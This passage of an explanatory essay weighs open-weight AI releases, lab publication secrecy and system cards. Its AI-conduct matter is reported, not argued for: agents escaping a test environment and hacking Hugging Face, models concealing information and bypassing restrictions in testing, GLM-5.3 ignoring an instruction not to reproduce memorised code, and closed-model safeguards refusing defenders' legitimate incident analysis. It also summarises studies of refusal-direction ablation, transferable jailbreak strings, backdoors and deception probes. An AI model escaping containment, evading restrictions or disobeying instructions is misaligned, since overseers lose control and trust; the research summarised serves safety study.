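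Still, he argued against the ban that would have protected his company most directly. The signatories have interests too, since Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run open models, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the computers. Axios points out that Google and OpenAI also depend on selling closed models, so that business alone can't explain why only Anthropic refused to sign. Motives are a reason to check both sides' claims, but they don't show which side is right.

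### What outsiders can learn from weights

Outsiders can usually study only a closed model's inputs and outputs. With the weights, they can also record the numbers the model computes as it runs, change them, and see how its answer changes. Several important safety studies depended on this access.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the internal activity of 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless requests. In each model they found one pattern that controlled refusal. Erasing the pattern made the model stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The finding helps explain why safety training is so easy to undo, but it also gave everyone with a copy of the weights a simple way to undo it.

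Other researchers have used the same kind of access to build defences. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained simple detectors to recognise dishonest answers from the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.3. When set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, the detectors caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests. The researchers didn't think the detectors were reliable enough to depend on, but nobody outside Meta could have tried the experiment without the weights.

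Work on open models can also expose weaknesses in closed ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the weights of Vicuna, an open model, to calculate strings of odd-looking characters that would make the model comply with harmful requests. The same strings often worked on the closed models behind ChatGPT, though rarely on Claude 2.

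These studies strongly support the claim about many examiners, but they don't show that every model has to be open. Researchers can learn a lot about language models in general from weaker open ones. A developer can also let chosen auditors look inside a closed model on secure machines, as Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. The drawback is that the developer then decides which auditors get access, unless a law takes that decision away.

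Weights also leave much about a model hidden. Without the training data, examiners may not be able to tell whether a model has seen a test before. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 on known software flaws and couldn't tell whether the model had worked out its attacks or remembered published ones, 日本時事新聞 reports. Examiners also can't rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when someone supplies a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some simple kinds of model a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that nobody can feasibly find, even with the weights.

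Outsiders would need logs of users' requests to learn how people use a model. A closed developer has these logs but rarely shares them, and nobody has a complete set for an open model. Weights also contain no record of how a lab behaves. If managers shortened the safety tests to meet a launch date, outsiders would have to learn this from employees or internal documents.

### GLM-5.3 under outside examination

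Within about two months of Z.ai releasing GLM-5.3's weights, CAISI, Japan's AI Safety Institute, Irregular, Epoch AI and Anthropic, a direct competitor of Z.ai, had all tested the model. None of them needed Z.ai's consent. Testers normally need the developer's help to test a closed model with its outer safeguards off, and the developer can close the account of a tester it dislikes.

Having several testers was useful because one of them initially got the wrong answer. Japan's institute used ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws, and scored each attempt from 0 to 16. GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61, while its predecessor, GLM-5.2, averaged 2.80. When the testers read the records, they found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's reasoning, including whether it passed earlier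 reasoning back to the model. GLM-5.3 then averaged 8.34 and GLM-5.2 3.37.

The new score was close to Z.ai's own figure of about 8.70. CAISI reported about 9.8, but it counted the best of three attempts. Outsiders could therefore confirm a developer's claim about its own product, which readers of a system card usually have to take on trust. The correction also had practical consequences, because on 2 October the Japanese institute had reported, from tests of GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit-building had spread to open models only to a limited extent, and by 30 October its result was rather different.

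Pogorelec reports that Irregular found a fault in GLM-5.3 unrelated to hacking skill. When researchers told the model not to reproduce code from memory, it repeatedly did so anyway, word for word, and used the code to reach correct answers. Anyone who checked only the answers would have missed this. The finding matters to companies that want to let the model work unsupervised.

But most of these tests studied behaviour, and an outsider could have run many of them through an API. Openness mainly made the testers independent of the developer. They published their results too late to affect the release.

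The signatories' comparison with open-source software is weak here. Finding a flaw in an ordinary program usually leads to a repair, but Fasano and colleagues could do nothing about the copies of GLM-5.3 that attackers already had. Openness also doesn't guarantee that anyone looks for flaws. The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL, an open-source program that protected much of the web, for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014.

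### Do defenders or attackers gain more?

The best case for the defenders came a week before the letter. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, discovered that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an autonomous system had carried out from start to finish. The system was OpenAI's, and according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, agents that OpenAI was evaluating had escaped from their test environment.

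To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face's staff needed a model to read large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code. They first tried leading closed models through their APIs, but the company, quoted in The Stack, said the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). So the staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. They advised other defenders to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident", as quoted in SC Media.

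Hugging Face signed the letter and its business depends on open models, but the episode is still good evidence. The attacker was a closed model, and Hugging Face got help from an open model when closed ones refused. Developers of closed models could fix part of the problem by approving defenders in advance, as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do. Using an open model also kept the attacker's data and the stolen passwords on Hugging Face's systems, an advantage that developers of closed models couldn't match so easily.

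But the case doesn't show that the strongest models should be open. GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse the attack, even though it was much worse than GLM-5.3 at building exploits. Defenders may be able to do a lot with open models that are of limited use to attackers.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect defenders to gain in the end. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models attackers and defenders searching the same software for flaws. When both search only a little, they tend to find different flaws, so attackers find plenty that nobody has repaired. As they search more thoroughly, they find mostly the same ones, and defenders can repair nearly everything an attacker might use. More searching therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. Cheap, capable AI models should speed up this process, but the paper's analysis doesn't show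 how long attackers would keep the advantage, and it assumes that defenders install their repairs.

Autumn 2026 looked something like the bad period. In October, developers disclosed so many critical flaws, including two in the programming language PHP, that people began calling it "Black October". A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Claude Mythos had leaked in April. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this but admitted he was nervous. He thought "fine" understated how expensive and turbulent the change in the software industry was.

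Black October isn't clear evidence against open weights. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the PHP flaws in audits using closed models from OpenAI and Google, and a surge in disclosures partly reflects the work of defenders. Attackers do use open models, and the Japanese institute cites a reported case in which intruders installed one on a cloud system they had taken over. But nobody has counted how often this happens or compared it with the number of attacks that open models helped to stop.

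The institute also suggested that defenders could use tests of the model to decide which flaws to fix first, since attackers can run the same model. If tests show that GLM-5.3 can exploit a particular flaw, a company can check whether it uses the affected software and, if so, fix the flaw sooner. The institute hasn't yet tested whether this leads to better decisions.

For hacking, the evidence doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders gain more. Defenders who repair software quickly probably gain from open models, and organisations that can't are probably worse off. Amodei's doubts are more persuasive for biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. His example of such a defence was Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines.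 Whether models can give that much help is still uncertain.

### Do open weights spread power?

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). The argument is strongest for models people have already downloaded, because anyone with a suitable machine can keep using them whatever a company or government does later. No free app can guarantee that. But the downloaded models become less useful each year as better ones appear, and having them doesn't guarantee access to the next version.

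The market evidence is less encouraging. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, a service where developers can rent models from many companies. Open models typically reached about 90% of the performance of closed ones and cost about 87% less, but made up only around a fifth of use. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch models, so the share elsewhere may well have been lower. Open models have improved since then, but Axios reports that businesses were still paying premium prices for Anthropic's closed models in July 2026, and that investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May.

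Open weights give customers an alternative, which limits what closed labs can charge for work that a slightly weaker model can do. But a company that switches from Claude to GLM-5.3 stops paying Anthropic and still has to buy or rent computers, very likely with Nvidia processors. Some of the power over AI therefore moves from labs to chip makers and cloud companies, many of which signed the letter. This fits Widder, Whittaker and West's argument that openness alone doesn't change who controls computing.

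Training is even more concentrated. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity. It also notes that some open-weight labs struggle to raise money because investors expect less profit from a model that anyone can get for free. Users of open models therefore also depend on a small group of mostly Chinese suppliers, any of which could stop releasing weights, as Meta did for a time.

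As a remedy, Hedlin proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American labs for releasing open models that meet set standards of performance and safety, with payment only on delivery. He also suggests that closed labs sell open labs the right to train on the closed models' outputs. The signatories asked for wider access to computing for start-ups and researchers, which suggests that they don't think open weights are enough either.

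Amodei also thinks power depends mainly on chips, but he draws a different conclusion. If a country can't build the most powerful models without enough chips, controlling chips matters more than controlling weights. He would use that control to keep authoritarian governments behind, which would also leave American companies, including his own, with a larger share of the world's most capable AI. He wants to prevent a dangerous concentration of power in the Chinese state, while many supporters of open weights are at least as worried about power concentrating in a handful of American labs.

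### What would change each side's mind

Both sides need better records of real hacking attacks. If investigators traced many serious break-ins to open models, and most victims were organisations that couldn't update in time, the signatories would have to explain why defenders' gains made up for the harm. Amodei would have less reason to treat open weights as a special danger in hacking if models as capable as GLM-5.3 stayed public for a year or two and losses didn't rise much. That result would be weak evidence about biological risk. A controlled trial would be more informative, testing whether current open models help novices do dangerous laboratory work more than the internet alone does.

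They also disagree about whether anyone should be able to stop a release. Amodei wrote that tests might show developers can reduce the risk, and cited modular training research that Anthropic had helped with. If a developer removed dangerous knowledge from a leading model and skilled attackers couldn't restore it at reasonable cost, his main objection to releasing that model would disappear. If attackers kept succeeding, the signatories could still defend release, but they would have to argue that the benefits justify irreversible harm. They asked for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", but waiting for a pandemic to demonstrate the harm would be waiting too long.

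The most useful evidence on whether open weights spread power would be how prices and the lag between open and closed models change as computing becomes more concentrated. If Chinese labs with few advanced chips keep releasing open models only months behind the closed ones, then access to chips matters less than Amodei thinks, and open weights may spread power more than Widder, Whittaker and West expect. If the lag grows to years, an open model will still be useful to a hospital or a small business, but it won't do much to limit the power of whoever owns the best closed model.

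## What is gained and lost when labs stop publishing research?

A lab can keep a model's weights closed and still publish how it built the model. Leading American labs mostly did this until the early 2020s. They now publish much less about how they build their strongest models, though they still release a good deal of research on safety and on scientific uses of AI.

A paper passes on knowledge instead of a working model. Someone who downloads a model's weights can use it the same day, while someone who reads a paper about it still has to write the code, collect the data and pay for the training, which other labs are best placed to do. In 2017, for example, Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Academics could study and improve it, and OpenAI used it to build products that now compete with Google's. Google could not have taken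 the paper back, just as a developer cannot take back released weights.

### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a way to judge whether publishing research makes misuse more or less likely. For attackers, it considers whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the research but not to discover it themselves. Who is in that zone depends on what the lab publishes.

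| What the lab publishes | What the recipient still needs | Who gains most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An insight or method | Skill, data and computing power | Strong teams that had not quite found it themselves |
| Training code | Data and computing power | Less skilled teams, since experts could rebuild the code from the paper |
| Weights | A machine to run them | People who cannot afford to train a model |

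Publication helps defenders only if a good defence exists and they can get it to everyone who needs it. Flaws in ordinary software meet both conditions unusually well. A programmer can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw by themselves. So security researchers have good reason to publish flaws once the software's maker has had time to fix them.

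Many AI researchers borrowed this reasoning, but Shevlane and Dafoe think it transfers badly to AI. They describe criminals who used AI to fake a chief executive's voice by phone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that. Outside AI, they cite a researcher who in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. They left out the other benefits of science, so a lab could accept their conclusion and still decide to publish.

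Since 2020, hacking has become one of the main worries about AI. The comparison with software flaws fits hacking better than it fits faked voices, but it still isn't exact. When Z.ai published its record of flaws in open-source projects, the maintainers had specific flaws to repair. A paper on how to train a model to find flaws doesn't identify any for them to fix, and it lets more people search for them.

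Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should decide whether to publish by asking what decision they would like the whole field to make. They reject researchers' common defense that a paper does little harm because someone else will soon publish the same thing, since if everyone relied on it, everything would be published. The marginal-risk test for releasing model weights has the same weakness, because each release makes the next one seem to add little risk.

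### Openness and the race to build advanced AI

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the race between developers as well as individual attackers. He thought almost any increase in openness would do good in the short run, because more people could use existing techniques at little cost. The effect over a somewhat longer period was less clear, because companies have less reason to pay for research if they can't keep the ideas to themselves, but letting researchers publish helps them hire, as Sutskever had pointed out.

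Bostrom's main worry was about the last stage before AI surpasses humans. If every lab has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in data and computing power, and the leader's advantage shrinks. Suppose making a finished system safe takes another six months. A lab that is a year ahead can do that work and still be first, but a lab that is one month ahead would lose its place to a competitor, perhaps one that skips the safety work. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs more slowly than the unsafe one.

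A close race also makes it less likely that one small group will control advanced AI, which was OpenAI's original argument for openness. Bostrom took this argument seriously but thought the loss of time for safety work mattered more to the risk of a permanent catastrophe. He also doubted that many competing AIs would protect people, because labs that share code may build systems with the same hidden fault.

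Bostrom considered the plan of starting open and closing later, which Sutskever had described privately in 2016. The early openness would have little downside, since most of what a lab published would have spread anyway by the time it mattered. But if a lab can close whenever it likes, its early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI. This was a good objection, and it describes OpenAI's later history fairly well.

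Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided that it doesn't reveal too much else. Developers can fool themselves about whether a system is safe more easily than about whether it is capable, because they get constant feedback on capability. Outsiders can correct such mistakes about safety. He added that the public can prepare for new technology if it knows labs' plans and what their systems can do, even without the technical details.

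### GPT-2: weights withheld, method published

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 8 million web pages. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse and automate spam. It withheld the full model, training data and training code, and quoted its Charter's forecast that it would publish less. But it published a technical paper and a much smaller model. OpenAI admitted that some researchers could reproduce the full model from what it had released. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss the risks.

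The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI's decision to hold back the full GPT-2 model. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, criticised the decision, arguing at first that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released a model, he argued instead that they were dangerous and that researchers therefore needed access to build defences. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile.

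By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had used its paper to reproduce GPT-2. Nobody had yet released a full-size model, and several teams had chosen to release theirs in stages, as OpenAI had. OpenAI's partners used the delay to study the risks. In one Cornell experiment, 72% of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected GPT-2's better samples.

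OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November. By then, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but said it couldn't know about every threat.

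That finding was weaker than it looks, because the public had been able to use only the smaller versions. But readers in Cornell's study had rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next size down, 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72, so the evidence probably applied to the full model too. Altman wrote in 2026 that the fear had "obviously" been misplaced. He seems to be right about GPT-2 itself, but that doesn't contradict OpenAI's 2019 prediction that misuse would become more likely as such models grew more reliable. Because of the delay, researchers went nine months without the largest model, which seems a small loss for finding out how such a release might go.

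### GPT-4: the method withheld

OpenAI did almost the opposite with GPT-4. In March 2023 it made the model widely available through its products, but published a 98-page report that left out the model's size and design, the hardware, the amount of computing, the data and the training method. Three years earlier, it had disclosed GPT-3's size and main data sources. OpenAI attributed the change to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", according to an article in The Verge quoted on downes.ca.

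OpenAI didn't say in that passage which part of the secrecy was for safety. Sutskever had said that competition was the main reason for it for the time being. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI’s Open-Source Policy*, he also said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong", arguing that AI would one day become too powerful to give away.

The secrecy immediately made work harder for people in cyber-defence. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) said the GPT-4 report left out almost everything needed to understand the model's design. The paper could only speculate that GPT-4 was a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its weights for each piece of text. It also couldn't determine whether certain faults in Microsoft's GPT-4 chatbot came from the design or the data.

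### Google DeepMind's publication rules

DeepMind changed later and from a higher starting point. In 2022 it produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to figures from the search company Zeta Alpha reported by Sifted. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the story relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the aim was to protect the company's competitive position.

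*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes a requirement for several approvals and a six-month embargo on papers that DeepMind considered strategic. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a researcher who could not imagine DeepMind releasing the Transformer paper now. Withholding that paper would have been a large loss to science, but Google understandably does not want to give competitors another such advance.

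The scientists also made the more serious allegation that DeepMind had held back research showing weaknesses in Google's own models, as well as research on weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the lab doesn't block papers on security flaws, and publishes them after giving the affected companies time to fix the flaws. Outsiders can't easily check which account is right, because suppressed papers leave no public record.

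### What labs publish in 2026

Google DeepMind still releases a lot of science. Its listed work from September 2026 includes AlphaGenome Atlas, a map of the predicted effects of changes to human DNA, and the weather model WeatherNext 3, neither of which reveals how to build Gemini. But even scientific work may be losing its protected position. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* reports that in July DeepMind disbanded the team behind AlphaFold, its protein-structure system. Hassabis stepped aside as chief executive soon after, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), and it is unclear whether the publication rules will stay in place under new leadership.

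Counts of papers don't show a general retreat from publishing. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that five leading AI conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) found that the number of preprints in the main category for AI rose from 12,520 in 2021 to 44,832 in 2025. Academic institutions still contributed the most papers.

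*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of papers at top conferences with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 9% in 2022, although it had fallen since 2020. The researchers suggest that companies were moving to quicker and cheaper ways of publishing, not necessarily doing less research.

These figures can't show whether OpenAI or DeepMind has become more secretive, since they combine the work of many institutions, most of which have never trained a leading model. Counting publications also ignores how much each one discloses, so the GPT-4 report would add one to OpenAI's total whatever it leaves out. A more useful study would record, year by year, whether each lab's reports on its main models disclose the size, data, computing and training method.

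On that measure the leading Chinese labs would probably do better than the American ones. In its December 2024 report on the model V3, DeepSeek gave the number of weights, the amount of training text and the hours of computing used. A month later it described how it had trained R1 to reason by rewarding correct answers, in enough detail for other groups to reproduce parts of the work within weeks. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025. But DeepSeek, like its Chinese competitors, has said little about what is in its training data. Chinese companies also publish many conference papers. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, Baidu and Jingdong among the ten companies with the most papers.

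### Is safety research the exception?

OpenAI predicted in its Charter that sharing safety research would become more important, and this has partly come true. Anthropic has published research on how models work inside, and OpenAI has published its method for testing what attackers could do with gpt-oss. In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic jointly warned that new training methods could make models' written reasoning less useful for monitoring them. Competitors would probably not have co-operated like this on a better way to train models. But nobody has measured whether labs now publish a larger share of their safety research than before, and DeepMind's alleged treatment of unflattering results suggests they may not.

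The distinction also blurs in practice. In 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour. They meant it as safety research, but OpenAI later used the same approach to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which set off much of the commercial race. Safety research can also help attackers directly, as Arditi and colleagues' work on refusals did.

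So when a lab decides whether to publish a paper, it has to consider who could use the result and for what, as well as its subject. A better test for dangerous behaviour is usually worth sharing, because any lab can run it and it doesn't make models more capable. It's harder to decide whether to share a method that makes models both more obedient and more useful. Sharing it probably still does good if careless labs would otherwise release less obedient models, but it will speed up the race somewhat.

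### What outsiders can no longer check

When GPT-4 came out, OpenAI said the model made things up less often than earlier models. Asked how, Sutskever replied, "We just teach it not to hallucinate" (Fortune, 2023). His colleagues mentioned the model's larger size, more data and six months of further training, part of it based on people's ratings of answers. Outsiders could test whether GPT-4 made fewer mistakes, but they couldn't find out which of these changes had helped, or whether the improvement would extend to subjects that OpenAI hadn't trained it on.

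A published method lets others repeat the work, which is a much stronger check than testing the finished product. Few groups can afford to repeat the training of a leading model, so this check works best for techniques that researchers can try on a small model, such as R1's reasoning method.

Papers also used to give outsiders a rough idea of what labs were working on. That matters more now that labs have unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports staff concerns about models that the public can't examine at all. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers who have written papers with staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, warn that labs have often not put safeguards on models they use internally. Publishing training recipes wouldn't show whether this is true. As Bostrom's argument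 implies, outsiders would learn more from an account of which models exist, what they can do and how the lab guards them.

Employees could disclose some of what labs don't publish, but labs can restrict them too. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, describes frustration at DeepMind's London offices over contracts that limit what staff may say about the company. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google says it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has changed its contracts for new employees. Researchers want it to change the old contracts as well.

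### Does secrecy reduce misuse, or slow the race?

Withholding the training recipe for a leading model does little to prevent ordinary misuse. In 2023, a criminal with the full recipe for GPT-4 could not have afforded to train it, and could already use the model through ChatGPT. Secrecy hinders governments and large companies more, because they have the money and staff to follow a recipe. Ordinary criminals gain more from papers describing attacks that take few resources, such as a new way to remove a model's refusals. Labs can reasonably delay those papers until developers have had time to respond, although developers cannot fix copies of open weights that people already have.

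Bostrom makes the better safety argument for secrecy, which is that it can preserve a lab's lead and so give the lab time to pause for safety work. His example is a six-month pause. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before launching GPT-4, and wrote in the GPT-4 system card that it did so partly because racing could lower safety standards. A lab with no lead might not have risked the delay.

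Secrecy doesn't seem to gain labs much more than that, however. In mid-2026, the best open models were only months behind closed ones at hacking, after American labs had published little about their methods for three years. Researchers change jobs, rivals train on a model's outputs, and several teams often find the same idea at about the same time. Competitors can also see from a successful product that something works and makes money. OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret, but Sifted reported in 2023 that Google wanted to release something bigger and better after seeing how much OpenAI expected to earn from its models.

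A few months' lead helps safety only if the lab uses the time for safety work. Labs that keep their methods secret to sell more have a strong reason to work on the next model instead.

Some people who worry about racing have proposed that labs share nearly all their research. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a treaty between the United States and China. AI researchers could see nearly anything that any one of them could see, such as training code or designs, and the two countries would agree to ban whatever looked too dangerous. Bostrom feared that shared methods would make it impossible for a leading lab to pause by itself. Under this plan no lab would have to, since each side could see whether the other had stopped. Both arguments seem sound, and which one applies depends on whether there is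 an agreement. Without one, a lab that published everything would give up its lead and get no promise in return.

### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

OpenAI cited both safety and competition when it withheld details of how it built GPT-4. Outsiders can't judge that explanation from the omissions alone. Competitors are best able to use details of how a leading model was built, so a lab that fears a reckless race would hide the same things as a lab that fears losing customers. Outsiders have to look at how a lab behaves when the two motives would lead to different decisions.

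If DeepMind did hold back papers showing that its own models perform badly, safety is a poor explanation, because such papers seldom help anyone build a weapon or a better model. But a lab may have a good reason to delay a paper that describes a working attack until someone has fixed the problem.

It also matters whom the lab tells. In 2019 OpenAI gave the full GPT-2 to outside researchers studying its dangers, set a date for reviewing its decision to withhold the model from the public, and published the researchers' findings. A lab worried about attackers has no reason to hide details from people who could help defend against attacks, if those people can keep a secret. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to give more technical details to third parties who would advise it on how much to publish. Doing so would have been good evidence of a safety motive if the public had later heard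 what the third parties advised.

The length of a delay can also suggest the reason for it. Six months is long enough to use an idea in a product before competitors see it. A delay that long would make sense as a safety measure only if someone were using the time to prepare a defence, and the reports about DeepMind's embargo mention no such preparation.

Labs still mix security reasons with commercial ones when they deal with outside reviewers. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a large say over what reviewers of their models could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Both had promised reviewers independence only weeks before. Anthropic replied that reviewers it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI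 said that it usually removes confidential details, but that reviewers can say so when the cuts are large. OpenAI could also label each cut as a security risk or a trade secret, and let the reviewer, who has seen the original, say publicly whether the labels are accurate.

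## What do labs tell the public, and does it bind them?

As leading labs published less about how they build models, they published more about how the models behave. They now publish long reports on what a new model can do, what went wrong in testing and what the lab promises to do about the dangers. These reports help outsiders only if they are accurate and reasonably complete. The promises don't constrain a lab unless it faces consequences for breaking them.

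### What the documents contain

The leading labs' system cards cover many of the same subjects. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's November 2026 card, including its findings on biological weapons, hacking, covert influence campaigns, alignment and model welfare.

A safety framework covers models that don't exist yet. The lab names the abilities it considers dangerous, sets a threshold for each, and describes the safeguards it will add when a model crosses one. Anthropic, for example, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

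Some labs also publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. These rules let outsiders tell whether a model's behavior is a fault or the company's decision. If a chatbot flatters its users and the rules forbid flattery, the training failed. Without published rules, users can't tell whether the company intended the flattery.

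Incident reports describe failures after they happen. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its systems had coordinated with each other, concealed information or bypassed restrictions during testing, according to AP's *OpenAI discloses AI models tried to evade restrictions* (2026).

### What a reader learns from one card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September. Both names refer to the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and hacking. Only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos directly.

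Anthropic judged in the summary, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It reported that the model had the strongest hacking abilities of any it had released. It also warned customers that Fable's filters would keep blocking some harmless requests. It rated the risk that a misaligned model would cause a catastrophe as "low". It had raised this rating from "very low" in August because of recent incidents in hacking tests.

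Companies don't usually say in launch documents that they have become less confident about a product's safety. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also reported unflattering results. In long conversations, the model had become safer on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. Working as an agent without the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

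Readers still have to take most of this on trust, including the judgement about CB-2. Anthropic also says very little about how it makes its models. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June, listed the number of weights, the architecture, the training data and the training methods as undisclosed.

Outside testers partly check what labs tell the public. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested Mythos 5.2 before its November release, and Anthropic printed METR's summary in the system card. METR worked without pay, through the API and with some information from Anthropic. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this arrangement, so readers can take it into account, but they can't see what, if anything, Anthropic changed.

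### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

One card shows what one lab chose to disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed source for comparing companies. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each one satisfied. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company releases it. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

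The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote reports on their own practices. The researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents and used an AI agent to search for anything they had missed. The other ten companies declined or didn't reply. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or add information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

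| Company | Model | Weights | Who wrote the initial report | Score out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Researchers | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 39 |
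| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Researchers | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Researchers | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | Researchers | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Researchers | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Researchers | 14 |

The average score was 40.69. Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for computing power and 29% for the models' effects on the world. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key facts about environmental impact.

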